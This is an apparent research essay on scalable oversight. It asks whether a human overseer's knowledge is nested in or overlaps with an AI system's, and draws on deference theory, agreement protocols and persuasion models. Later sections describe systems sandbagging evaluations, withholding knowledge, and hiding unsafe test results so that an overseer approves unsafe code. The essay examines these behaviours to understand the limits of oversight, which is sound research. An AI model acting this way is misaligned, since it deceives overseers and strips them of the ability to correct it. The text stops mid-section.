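# Nested and Overlapping Knowledge Between Human Overseers and the AI Systems They Supervise

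## What does it mean to know less than a system, or to know different things?

Developers of AI systems depend on people to tell good behaviour from bad. During training, raters compare a model's answers, and their preferences become the reward that shapes its later answers. After release, users and reviewers decide whether to act on what the model produces. We call the evaluator the overseer and the AI being evaluated the system. The overseer is usually a person, but sometimes a weaker AI model that the developers trust.

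Oversight depends on the overseer noticing when the system is wrong, and that is getting harder. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that outputs grow longer and more complex with every model generation, while the people checking them work under time pressure and pass their own mistakes into the systems they train. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defined as supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. The problem also arises once a system is in use, when, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the overseer is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

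Writers usually call the overseer "weaker" and the system "stronger", but those words cover two different situations. Suppose a diagnostic system reads a scan and makes better diagnoses than either of two doctors. The first doctor has only a blurry printout of the scan, while the second has the printout and has also examined the patient. If the system could share all its information, the first doctor's opinion would add nothing, but the second doctor's might still change the diagnosis. The first doctor's knowledge is nested in the system's, while the second doctor's overlaps with it, since they share some information and each has relevant information the other lacks. Schemes for supervising AI usually assume one of these structures, often implicitly, and their guarantees depend on which one holds.

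(The phrase "nested scalable oversight", which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses for a chain in which trusted weak AIs align stronger ones and those align still stronger ones, refers to a different idea.)

### Signals and partitions

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) describes economists' standard formal method for comparing what two parties know. It starts with a list of the possible states of the world. A party's observations sort these states into groups, which together form a partition. The party learns which group contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that group apart. In the strictest form of nesting, each of the system's groups fits inside one of the overseer's. The system's partition is then a refinement of the overseer's, and the system can work out exactly what the overseer saw.

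Liang also gives a small example that shows how far two parties can be from this. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, are equally likely. One party learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. The other learns whether it is in {1, 3} or in {2, 4}. The question is whether the state is in {1, 4}. Whatever each party observes, it puts the chance at one half. But the two observations together identify the state, which settles the question.

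Most real observations are noisier than this. A medical test, for example, comes back positive for some healthy patients. To model this noise, Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, follow earlier work by Gentzkow and Kamenica and pair every state with a number between 0 and 1, which represents the chance events that determine what a party sees. A signal is then a partition of these pairs. Because both parties' signals partition the same set, the description specifies how their mistakes are correlated as well as how often each party is mistaken.

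Strict refinement asks for slightly more than one needs when thinking about oversight. The doctor with the printout may misread it in ways the system cannot predict, and yet those misreadings carry no news about the patient. So the useful definition concerns the question at hand. Write θ for the true answer, S for the system's signal and H for the overseer's. The overseer's knowledge is nested in the system's when

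P(θ | S, H) = P(θ | S)

for every combination of signals that can occur. In words, anyone who has the whole of S learns nothing more about θ from H. Knowledge overlaps when H can still shift the probabilities for someone who has S, and S can still shift them for someone who has H.

The system's knowledge can also be nested inside the human's. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, define an AI assistant with "no private information" as one whose observations are a function of the human's. In other models, the two sets of knowledge overlap. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the human and the AI both see the public state of the game, but each also observes a hidden parameter that the other does not. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for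 Scalable Oversight*, makes similar distinctions between the knowledge of two AI models that debate each other.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

A system can be right more often than its overseer without knowing everything the overseer knows, although a classic result in statistics can seem to suggest otherwise.

A garbling of a signal is what remains after someone adds noise to it, or discards part of it, without looking at the truth again. The blurry printout is a garbling of the scan. Formally, let σ(s | θ) be the chance that a signal takes the value s when the truth is θ. Another signal σ′ is a garbling of σ if there is some rule γ(s′ | s), which turns s into s′ at random and takes no account of θ, such that

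σ′(s′ | θ) = Σₛ γ(s′ | s) σ(s | θ).

In the early 1950s David Blackwell proved that ranking sources by garbling is equivalent to ranking them by usefulness. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) restates the theorem as saying that one source dominates another if and only if every decision maker either prefers it or is indifferent. One direction is easy to see, because whoever holds the better source can garble it herself and then act as the holder of the worse source would. More surprisingly, whenever no such garbling exists, the supposedly worse source does better for some decision. Blackwell's ordering is therefore partial, and many pairs of sources can't be ranked.

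However, accuracy does determine the ranking for a yes-or-no question if each party is equally likely to be wrong whether the true answer is yes or no. The less accurate signal is then always a garbling of the more accurate one (Liang sets the proof as an exercise). The answers of a system that is 90% accurate are therefore at least as useful for every decision as those of an overseer who is 70% accurate.

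But this ranking compares the sources as if a decision maker could have only one of them. It depends on how often each value of a signal occurs under each possible truth, not on how the two signals relate on the same occasion. Liang illustrates this with measurements of an unknown quantity that has a variance of 1. A good instrument has an error variance of 1 and a poor one has 2, so the poor reading is a garbling of the good one. If the poor instrument copies the good one's reading and adds some error, it is useless to anyone who has the good reading, and the remaining variance is 0.5 with or without it. If the two instruments' errors are instead independent, with the same variances as before, having both readings lowers the remaining variance to 0.4.

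Blackwell's ordering thus permits nesting without requiring it. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2022), in *Information Hierarchies*, note that if one source ranks above another, there is always a pair of signals with the same properties in which the better one contains the worse. They also show that this does not hold in general for more than two sources.

An overseer already has a signal of her own, so she needs a way to compare signals that holds up in the presence of other information. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) works out when one signal is more valuable than another regardless of what else the decision maker can see. The condition, called "reveal-or-refine", is that every realisation of the better signal must either reveal the truth or pin down what the other signal showed. A system that is right 90% of the time does not reveal the truth outright, and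 the overseer cannot tell from its accuracy whether its output pins down what she saw.

### A system at 90% and an overseer at 70%

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. The system judges it correctly 90% of the time and the overseer 70% of the time, and neither is biased towards "true" or "false". At least two different situations are consistent with these figures.

In the nested world, the overseer's judgement is the system's judgement flipped at random a quarter of the time. She is therefore right 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70). In the overlapping world, she judges separately and is wrong 30% of the time, whether or not the system is wrong. The chance of each combination, such as her being right and the system wrong, is therefore the product of the two individual probabilities.

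| | Nested | Overlapping (independent errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67.5% | 63% |
| System right, overseer wrong | 22.5% | 27% |
| System wrong, overseer right | 2.5% | 7% |
| Both wrong | 7.5% | 3% |
| System right, given that they agree | 90% | 95.5% |
| System right, given that they disagree | 90% | 79.4% |

The last two rows show how the two worlds differ. In the nested world, the system's favoured answer is 90% likely to be correct whether the overseer agrees (67.5 out of 75) or disagrees (22.5 out of 25). In the overlapping world, her agreement raises that probability to 95.5% (63 out of 66), and her disagreement lowers it to 79.4% (27 out of 34).

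Suppose the overseer approves the system's answer only when it matches her own. In the nested world, she approves 75% of cases, and 10% of those are wrong, the same error rate as if she had approved everything. The answers she holds back are no more likely to be wrong than the ones she approves. In the overlapping world, she approves 66% of cases, and 4.5% of those are wrong, so the rule does lower the error rate.

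The value of the overseer's own signal depends on the decision she faces. If she has to pick either "true" or "false", she should go with the system in both worlds, because even its lowest chance of being right, 79.4%, is well above a half. Her own signal never changes her choice. Now suppose she can also withhold approval, and approving a wrong answer does twelve times as much harm as approving a right one does good. Approval is then worthwhile only when the probability that the answer is correct exceeds 12/13, or about 92.3%. In the nested world no answer exceeds that threshold, so she should approve nothing. In the overlapping world every answer they agree on exceeds it, and approving those answers yields an average gain of 0.63 − 12 × 0.03 = 0.27 per claim.

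The row where the system is wrong and the overseer is right gives the correction share. It is 7% in the overlapping world and 2.5% in the nested one, where a few random flips happen to land on the system's mistakes. Nobody can use those corrections, because for each flip that repairs a wrong answer, nine others spoil a right one, and nothing in the two signals distinguishes the two kinds of flip. So a positive correction share does not by itself prove that the overseer knows something the system does not. The same is true of measured shares, such as the 12.7% that Shi and colleagues found.

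A better check is whether the system's accuracy changes with the overseer's answer, as it does in the overlapping column of the table. Even this check can mislead if it uses only the system's final answers, because the system may be nearly certain about some claims and close to guessing on others. If the overseer also does worse on the hard claims, the two will tend to agree on the easy ones. The system will then be more accurate when they agree, even though its own confidence already reflected which claims were easy. To rule this out, one would have to compare cases in which the system was equally confident.

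The overseer also may not see all the information the system has. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat an AI agent's information as one of several things its designer does not know. In their model, a more capable agent can pass for a less capable one, for instance by underperforming on an evaluation, but not the reverse. In terms of signals, a system can always garble its own signal, but it cannot recover the original from a garbled one. So when an overseer seems to know something the system does not, the system may know it too and have withheld it.

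### Observations, consequences and wants

So far, knowing something has meant having observed it, as in the partition model. In that model, a party knows a fact if it is true in every state the party has not ruled out, so the party automatically knows all the logical consequences of what it has observed. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical omniscience, and it overstates what real parties know. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* gives the example of security analysts, who want to reason about adversaries who cannot factor a large number and so are not logically omniscient. The problem is worse with people. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) objects that the model assumes human operators know far more than anyone could expect them to.

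*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the example of a person who knows that 43 × 37 = 1591 and yet, in another sense, doesn't know the prime factors of 1591, because knowing a fast way to multiply is not the same as knowing a fast way to factor. Likewise, a code reviewer who has the complete source code knows less than the system if it has found a security hole and she has not. Under the partition model, the two would count as equally informed, because she has made every observation about the code that the system has. It therefore makes sense to count what each party has worked out as part of its signal.

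The distinction between observations and computed consequences still matters, because an overseer catches up on them in different ways. Once the system gives her 43 and 37, she can multiply them herself without trusting anyone. If it reports what was in a log file that no longer exists, she cannot confirm the report by calculation.

A human and an AI system can also differ in their knowledge of what people want. In assistance games, the models that Emmons and colleagues study, only the human has this knowledge. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) argues that, in practice, judging whether a model's behaviour fits human intentions requires human grounding, particularly in unfamiliar situations.

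Whether an overseer knows less than a system or knows different things can depend on whether the question is about observations, consequences or what people want. For example, an AI agent that rewrites a company's payroll program may have read every file, run every test and traced how each change affects each payslip, while the manager supervising it has skimmed a summary. On whether the new program computes the same totals as the old one, her knowledge is nested in the agent's, and her doubts add no information to what it already has. But she may also know, as the agent does not, that the staff would prefer a slower program whose payslips they can read. In that case, their knowledge overlaps on whether to install the new version, because each knows something relevant that the other doesn't.

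## If the system is honest, should the overseer defer to it or combine views?

An honest system reports the probability it actually assigns to an answer, which a system with aims of its own might not do. Given an honest report, the overseer can defer by adopting the system's probability as her own, or combine it with what she already knows.

When her knowledge is nested in the system's, she should defer on questions of fact. This follows from the law of iterated expectations: a person's best estimate of something now is the average of the estimates she might reach with more information, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. Let Y be 1 if the answer is "true" and 0 if it is "false", so that an estimate of Y is also the probability of "true". The system reports r = E[Y | S]. The overseer knows r and her own signal H, so for her

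E[Y | r, H] = E[ E[Y | S, H] | r, H ].

If the overseer's knowledge is nested within the system's, H adds nothing to S, and the inner estimate E[Y | S, H] equals r. She already knows r, so the average is also r, and she should adopt it whatever she saw herself. If their knowledge only overlaps, the inner estimate depends on H, and the average will usually differ from r. The argument assumes that both share a prior and that the system draws the right conclusions from its signal.

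To see what is at stake, take again the system that is right 90% of the time and the overseer who is right 70% of the time. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses 5, and doing nothing gains 0. The average result per claim is then:

| Policy | Nested | Overlapping (independent errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Always act on the overseer's answer | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Always act on the system's answer | 0.40 | 0.40 |
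| Act only when the two agree | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Accepting the system's answers only when the overseer agrees with them helps if their knowledge overlaps, with each knowing things the other doesn't. It makes results worse if the system knows everything the overseer knows and more, because most of the answers held back are right.

### How to combine two opinions

If the overseer's and the system's errors are independent and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the overseer can multiply the odds. The system's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and her 70% is odds of 7 to 3. When they agree, the product is 21 to 1, or the 95.5% found earlier. When they disagree, she multiplies the system's odds by 3 to 7 and gets 27 to 7, or the 79.4% found earlier.

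Multiplying the overseer's odds by the system's gives the wrong answer when both rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a disease, and then a doctor and a system both read a lab report that favours it by 4 to 1. The system also has a scan that favours it by 3 to 1, so its odds are 12 to 1. The doctor examines the patient and finds signs that count against the disease by 2 to 1, which leaves her at 2 to 1 in favour. Multiplying their odds gives 24 to 1, or 96%, but that counts the lab report twice. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, counting each once gives 4 × 3 ÷ 2, or 6 to 1. That is about 86%, lower than the system's own 92%. The doctor agrees that the patient is probably ill, but what she alone knows should make the system less confident. To combine the two views correctly, she has to know how much of her opinion rests on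 evidence the system has already used, and clinicians can misjudge this.

Averaging the overseer's probability with the system's is not a safe way to combine them. *Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson, 2026) describes a theorem by Dmitri Gallow about someone who would adopt either of two experts' probabilities if she heard only that one. If she thinks the experts might disagree, she cannot also plan to settle every disagreement with the same weighted average. An overseer is in this position if her own judgement and the system's are each reliable on their own. Snow Zhang later proved that if each expert can give only finitely many different probabilities, the right probability will not lie strictly between theirs in at least one possible disagreement. When two parties agree for independent reasons, the right probability can also be higher than either of theirs, as the 95.5% shows.

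### Database experts and analyst experts

There are two reasons to defer to someone. A database expert deserves deference because she has more information, and an analyst expert because she is better at working out what information implies, even if she lacks some of the facts. The names come from the philosopher Ned Hall, whose *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004) discusses how rational belief should follow objective chance.

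Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns a similar distinction into formulas. Let P be your probabilities and P′ your adviser's, and let X be whatever you know that she doesn't. If you defer to both her information and her judgement, you treat her as what Elga calls an expert, and for any claim A

P(A | adviser has P′) = P′(A).

If you defer only to her judgement, you treat her as a guru, and

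P(A | adviser has P′) = P′(A | X).

Elga's example is a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5% without knowing that you have been seeding the clouds. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than her 5%.

An overseer with nested knowledge can use the first formula. If her knowledge overlaps with the system's, she needs the second, which requires her to trust the system's reasoning. In practice, using the second formula may only mean adding what she knows to the prompt and asking again. But Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable outside idealised cases. For example, if a forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that something had gone wrong with the forecaster rather than defer.

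### Deferring to a system that doubts itself

Elga's first formula, which philosophers call Reflection, also fails for experts who are unsure whether their own opinions are the ones to defer to. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such experts modest.

In one of their examples, there are two possibilities, a and b, which you consider equally likely. You know that the expert assigns 90% probability to a if a is true, and 80% to b if b is true. So if you learn that the expert assigns 90% to a, you become certain of a rather than adopting the 90% yourself. Before you learn the expert's probabilities, you would still be glad to let it bet on your behalf, because its probabilities are closer to the truth than your 50%, whichever possibility is true.

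The most popular repair is to adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning what its own probabilities are. This is too permissive. If either a or b is true, and the expert gives only 20% to whichever one is true, you can satisfy the repaired principle while knowing that the expert would lose every bet between them.

Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring, for any decision, to let that person's probabilities make it rather than your own. They compare it to granting power of attorney, and call the principle Value. They prove that, with finitely many possibilities, it is equivalent to a condition on opinions called Total Trust:

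E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t,

for every quantity X and threshold t. Here E(X) is the expert's estimate and E_π is yours. In words, on learning that the expert's estimate is at least t, you should have an estimate of at least t as well. (With infinitely many possibilities the equivalence breaks down in both directions, as Weatherson shows, though one of his counterexamples needs unlimited payoffs.)

The overseer in the table can apply this test. Before she looks at a claim, she should prefer the system's decision to her own. If she then looks and thinks the system is wrong, she should still move to 90% in the nested world when the system reports 90%. In the overlapping world she should move only to 79.4%, so Total Trust fails. Acting on the system's answer there would lose her about 0.24 on average, so she should no longer hand over the decision.

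An overseer can defer to a system on some questions and not others. Dorst and colleagues describe someone who trusts a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They also found that when deference covers only certain questions, Value and Reflection are not equivalent, even for an expert who has no doubts about itself. An overseer could therefore prefer a system's decisions about code to her own while still adjusting the probabilities it reports.

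A party with more information can also make worse decisions if it does not know what its information is. In an example of Weatherson's, a bet pays 3 in the first of three equally likely cases, pays 9 in the second and loses 6 in the third. The better-informed party recognises the second and third cases when they occur, so it takes the bet in the second and declines it in the third. In the first case, it cannot rule out the third, so it averages 3 and −6 and refuses a bet it would have won. Its average gain is 3. A less informed party rules out nothing in the first case and only the first case in the second, so it takes the bet both times. It recognises the third case and declines, and its average gain is 4. The better-informed party's mistake in the first case is not to notice that it would have recognised the third case if it had occurred. Deference to a better-informed system thus depends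 on the system drawing conclusions from what it has failed to observe as well as from what it has observed.

### Does talking pool what each side knows?

So far the system has sent one message and the overseer has responded. If they kept exchanging messages, both might end up knowing everything that either of them knows.

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes this look promising. Suppose two perfectly rational parties share a common prior, and their probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Then their probabilities must be equal, even if they have observed different things. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how the parties could reach agreement. The parties take turns announcing their current probabilities, each updating on what the other has announced. If there are finitely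 many possible states, they agree after finitely many rounds.

But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also pointed out that the parties can agree without having pooled their information. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, illustrate this with two random bits, much like Liang's four-state example. Suppose the system and the overseer each toss a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the coins match. Each announces a probability of one half whether their own coin landed heads or tails, so neither learns anything from the other's announcement. They will keep agreeing on one half however many times they repeat it, even though telling each other how their coins landed would answer the question.

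Agreement does imply full pooling when the parties' signals are what economists call substitutes, meaning roughly that each signal is worth less to someone who already has the other. Two blood tests for the same infection are often substitutes. The coins are the reverse, because each is worthless alone but together they are decisive. According to Collina and colleagues, Frongillo and co-authors proved in 2023 that, under a condition of this kind, rational parties who agree arrive at the same probability they would have reached by sharing all their evidence.

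Conversation can also work when signals are not substitutes. Suppose a system measures a tumour, but its reading is the true size plus a distortion caused by how the patient was lying. The overseer saw how the patient was lying and can calculate the distortion, but she has no information about this tumour's size. Suppose also that the size and the distortion, each measured from its average, are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The system's best estimate of the size is then half its reading, and the overseer's is always zero. Deferring to the system leaves half of the original variance, and no formula that combines only those two estimates can do better. But if the overseer hears the system's estimate before giving hers, she can double it to recover the reading and subtract the distortion to get the exact size, even though her accuracy alone is no better than chance.

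In the coin example, one party could solve the problem by saying which way its coin landed. More generally, people can share evidence and reasons instead of probabilities, but groups are bad at this. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between candidates for student president. When everyone had read all the facts, most groups picked the best candidate. When the facts in that candidate's favour were scattered among the members, so that each member's own facts made someone else look better, most groups picked someone else. Together, the members still had all the facts, but they didn't share enough of them in discussion. Psychologists call this way of distributing facts a hidden profile.

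Part of the explanation is probability. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows, a fact known to all four will come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact only one of them knows. An overseer and a system discussing a case may likewise spend most of the conversation on what they both already know, and take their agreement about it as reassurance.

### Reaching agreement without perfect rationality

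Some evidence is also hard to put into words. A doctor may notice how a patient smells or reacts to touch but be unable to turn that into input for a model. Asking for numerical estimates avoids this difficulty, but the classic theorems require both parties to share a correct prior and update it perfectly, which no doctor does.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, drop both requirements. Their protocol works as follows.

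1. A case arrives, such as a patient. The model sees its data on the patient, and the doctor sees hers.
2. The model announces a prediction, and the doctor replies with her own.
3. They keep taking turns, each free to revise in light of what the other has announced, until two successive predictions differ by no more than a chosen amount ε.
4. Both then learn the true outcome and move on to the next case.

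The protocol requires a form of calibration instead of perfect rationality. A forecaster is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which they announce a 70% chance of rain. Collina and colleagues require "conversation calibration", which applies the same test separately for each value of the other party's last announcement. Among the cases where the doctor had just said 40% and the model replied 70%, for example, the outcome should have occurred 70% of the time. Neither party has to be calibrated given the whole conversation, which would be much harder. The paper also gives an efficient method for converting any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever it is talking to.

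If both parties meet it, then over enough cases their estimates come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of them, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This happens because disagreement improves accuracy. Take the cases in which the doctor's estimate was 40% and the model's next estimate was 70%. The outcome occurs in 70% of them, so the model's average squared error is lower than the doctor's by the square of the gap between their estimates. If the two are still more than ε apart in at least a fraction δ of cases, the average error over all cases falls by at least δε² each round. Squared error on a probability cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so this can't go on for more than 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

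That ceiling allows up to 1,000 rounds for the parties to agree within ten percentage points in 90% of cases. In a second version of the protocol, the parties name only the action they would take, such as ordering a test. This version needs at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 with the same values, where ε now measures how much worse each party thinks the other's choice is. A doctor would still not go through 100 rounds for every patient, though real conversations may reach agreement much sooner than the worst case.

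The 2024 protocol makes the final predictions more accurate than either party's first ones, but it does not ensure that the parties have pooled what they know. For example, two parties who keep saying "one half" about the coins are perfectly calibrated, even though they have not combined their knowledge.

In *Collaborative Prediction*, each party has a set of prediction rules that use only its own data, and a third set uses both parties' data. The aim is to predict as well as the best rule in the third set without either party seeing the other's data. Collina and colleagues need two conditions to achieve this.

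The first is a stronger version of conversation calibration. It again groups the cases by what the other party last announced and what this party replied. Within each group, none of this party's own rules may do better than the prediction it actually gave. This means each party's predictions already use whatever its own data could add at that point in the conversation.

The second condition, called weak learning, requires that whenever some rule using both parties' data beats a constant guess, some rule using only one party's data also beats it, if only slightly. Under this condition, once the conversation reaches a point where neither party can improve on the current prediction, no joint rule can improve on it either. If a joint rule could, it would beat a constant guess within some group of cases that share the same prediction. One party would then also have a rule that beats the constant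 guess in that group, so that party could have improved the prediction after all.

When both conditions hold, the average gap between the final predictions and the best joint rule shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, provided the conversations can also get longer. Linear rules of limited size satisfy the weak learning condition. A linear rule on both parties' data is the sum of one part for each party, so if the sum tracks the outcome at all, at least one part must track it a little. The coin example does not satisfy the condition, because neither coin alone helps predict whether the two match.

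The result therefore guarantees less than full pooling. It requires no assumption about how the cases arise, unlike the result for substitutes. But an overseer and a system who use it with linear rules will match only the best linear predictor on their combined data, and may miss anything that depends on how their facts interact. Collina and colleagues also prove that an approach of this kind needs the weak learning condition. For any sets of rules that violate it, there are cases in which both parties have learned all they can from their own data, but a joint rule would still do better.

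The parties also can't skip the conversation and apply a formula to their first answers. The same paper gives a case in which the best predictors for each side and for the combined data are all linear, yet no function of the two separate predictions matches the joint one. It also cites a result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that any method of combining fixed predictions without interaction must sometimes do worse than the worse of the two parties, unless it always follows the same one.

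How much of this carries over to supervising AI depends partly on whether people are calibrated in the required sense. The conversion method can calibrate the model, but the overseer has to meet the condition herself. The protocols also reveal the right answer after every conversation, and the method uses these answers to keep the model's predictions calibrated. This is realistic for a rain forecast or many diagnoses. But after a long piece of AI research or a large software project, there may be nobody who can say what the right answer was, and then neither the overseer nor the system can check whether its 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time.

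## What can an overseer learn from one better-informed system with aims of its own?

A system with aims of its own may report whatever leads to the decisions it wants, whether or not it believes what it reports. A coding agent, for example, might have learned in training to say whatever gets its changes approved. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, using models in which a better-informed sender advises a receiver who has to act. A rational receiver who understands the sender's strategy can always ignore what it says, so on average she does at least as well as she would using only her own knowledge. How much she gains depends on what the sender can do with its information.

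### When the system can say anything

Cheap talk is communication that the receiver cannot verify and that does not directly affect the sender's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a biased sender can convey this way.

Suppose an AI agent knows how many hours of computing time a job needs, while the overseer considers every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely. She wants to grant exactly what the job needs, and the agent aims to get 10 hours more. For each of them, the loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the hours granted and their target. If she believed the agent's figures, it would add 10 to all of them. If she subtracted 10 to correct for this, it would add 20, and so on, so no exact figure is credible.

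The agent can still convey coarser information. Suppose it reports only whether the job needs less or more than 30 hours, and the overseer grants the average of that range, 15 or 65. If the job needs exactly 30 hours, the agent wants 40, which is 25 away from either grant. It prefers 15 for a shorter job and 65 for a longer one, so it has no reason to lie. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender always reveals only the interval that contains the truth. In this example, each interval has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 40 hours, so a third would not fit. The two intervals cut the overseer's average squared error from 833 to 308. With a bias of 25 hours or more, the agent could convey nothing.

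Crawford and Sobel also showed that the receiver learns more as the two parties' interests get closer, if they settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals. They may instead settle on a "babbling" equilibrium, which always exists, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. In that equilibrium, the messages have nothing to do with the truth and the receiver rightly ignores them. Cheap talk is therefore not guaranteed to tell an overseer anything she didn't already know.

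The overseer may also end up deciding in name only. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study a receiver who knows little about the many actions available to her. They find an equilibrium in which she does what the sender would have done with full authority. The outcome is efficient but is the sender's favourite, whereas the equilibria in the 1982 model favour the receiver.

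### When the system can withhold evidence but not forge it

Some evidence, such as a proof or a test the overseer can rerun, is hard to fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) traces the study of such evidence to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie.

The overseer can then learn everything, even from a system whose only aim is to impress her. Suppose a system has a test score from 0 to 10 and aims to make her estimate of that score as high as possible. A system with a 10 will show it. If she sees no score, she can infer that it is 9 or less, so a system with a 9 will also show its score to avoid being mistaken for one with a lower score. The same reasoning applies to 8, then 7, and so on. Only a system with a 0 has nothing to gain by showing its score, so she can infer that a system that shows no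 score has a 0.

This argument holds only if the overseer knows that the system has a score. Suppose 80 out of 100 code changes are safe, and she approves a change if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The system has run a conclusive test on 60% of the safe changes and 60% of the unsafe ones, but she can't tell which changes it tested. It shows her the 48 safe results and hides the 12 unsafe ones. She then sees no result for 52 changes: the 12 it hid and 40 it never tested, of which 32 are safe. Each of these 52 is about 62% likely to be safe as far as she can tell, so she approves them all, including all 20 unsafe changes. She would catch the 12 hidden ones if she could see which tests the system had run, and all 20 if she knew it had tested every change.

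### When the system chooses what to find out

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who chooses what evidence to gather but must report whatever it shows. Their example is a prosecutor who gains from convicting any defendant, guilty or innocent. He chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must by law disclose the full results. The prior probability of guilt is 30%. The judge wants to be right as often as possible, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%.

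A judge tries 700 defendants, of whom 210 are guilty. With no investigation, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If an investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. The investigation that gets the prosecutor the most convictions implicates all 210 guilty defendants and 210 of the 490 innocent ones. Half of the people it implicates are guilty, so she convicts all 420, or 60% of the defendants. No investigation could get him more convictions, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and only 210 defendants are. She is right about the 210 guilty defendants and the 280 innocent ones she acquits, or 70% of the 700. That is no better than acquitting everyone, even though she knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

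Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems with a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. The sender can produce any distribution of beliefs whose average is the prior, so his highest possible average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

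The prosecutor's power comes from binding himself in advance. If he could say anything after seeing the outcome, he would call everyone guilty, and the judge would acquit them all. An AI system might be similarly bound if its behaviour is fixed and the overseer has seen enough of its reports turn out right or wrong to know how reliable each kind is. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other communication game lets a sender gain more than this one. So the prosecutor could not get more than 60% of defendants convicted, however he communicated with a rational judge who initially puts the chance of guilt at 30% and has no other information.

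A system can also become more informative if it can commit in advance to a way of reporting. The agent that wants 10 extra hours would commit to revealing everything. It can't raise the average grant, because a rational overseer's estimates are right on average whatever the agent reveals. Vague reports would only make the grants fit the jobs less well, which the agent dislikes too. The prosecutor, by contrast, garbles his evidence because he wants the same verdict whatever the truth is.

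### A judge with a clue of her own

Suppose the judge also has a clue, such as her impression of a witness. The clue points to guilt for 70% of guilty defendants and 30% of innocent ones, and its errors are independent of the investigation's. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle such cases by averaging the sender's payoff over everything the receiver might have seen.

By itself, the clue doesn't make her more accurate. It points to guilt for 147 guilty and 147 innocent defendants, and she convicts them all because their chance of guilt is exactly 50%. She acquits the other 406, of whom 63 are guilty. She is right about 147 + 343 = 490 defendants, or 70%, as before.

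If the prosecutor sees the clue before choosing an investigation, he can tailor the investigation to it. He needs no further evidence against the 294 defendants the judge would convict anyway. Among the other 406, he implicates the 63 who are guilty and 63 of the innocent. That brings convictions to 420 of the 700 defendants, or 60%. The judge is right about 147 + 63 + 280 = 490 of them, which is again 70%.

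If the prosecutor can't see the judge's clue, his evidence has to persuade her whichever way the clue points. A clue pointing to innocence multiplies the odds of guilt by 3/7, so to be sure of a conviction, his report must bring the chance of guilt to 70% before she considers the clue. He can do this by implicating all 210 guilty defendants and only 90 innocent ones. She convicts those 300, or 43%, and is right about 210 + 400 = 610 defendants, or 87%. His payoff is 0 for a belief μ below 0.3, 0.3 + 0.4μ from there up to 0.7, and 1 from 0.7 on. The concave curve rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.7, which gives 3/7 at the prior of 0.3. Without an investigation, she would have convicted 42% with only the clue to go on, so he only slightly prefers to investigate.

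The judge convicts everyone the investigation implicates, whichever way her hidden clue points, and she knows the rest are innocent, so the clue never changes a verdict. It still makes her more accurate, because the prosecutor can no longer rely on weak evidence. Someone who counted how often she overruled him would find no cases and might wrongly conclude that her knowledge was useless.

When the system has its own aims, the overseer's signal can be useful even if it adds nothing about the truth, which isn't so with an honest system. A thorough enough investigation would settle the defendant's guilt and make the judge's clue redundant, but she still gains from the clue if the prosecutor can't predict what she has seen. An overseer loses this advantage when the system can work out her signal, as it can under the strict, partition form of nesting.

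The size of the gain is fragile, as the results for a slightly better clue show.

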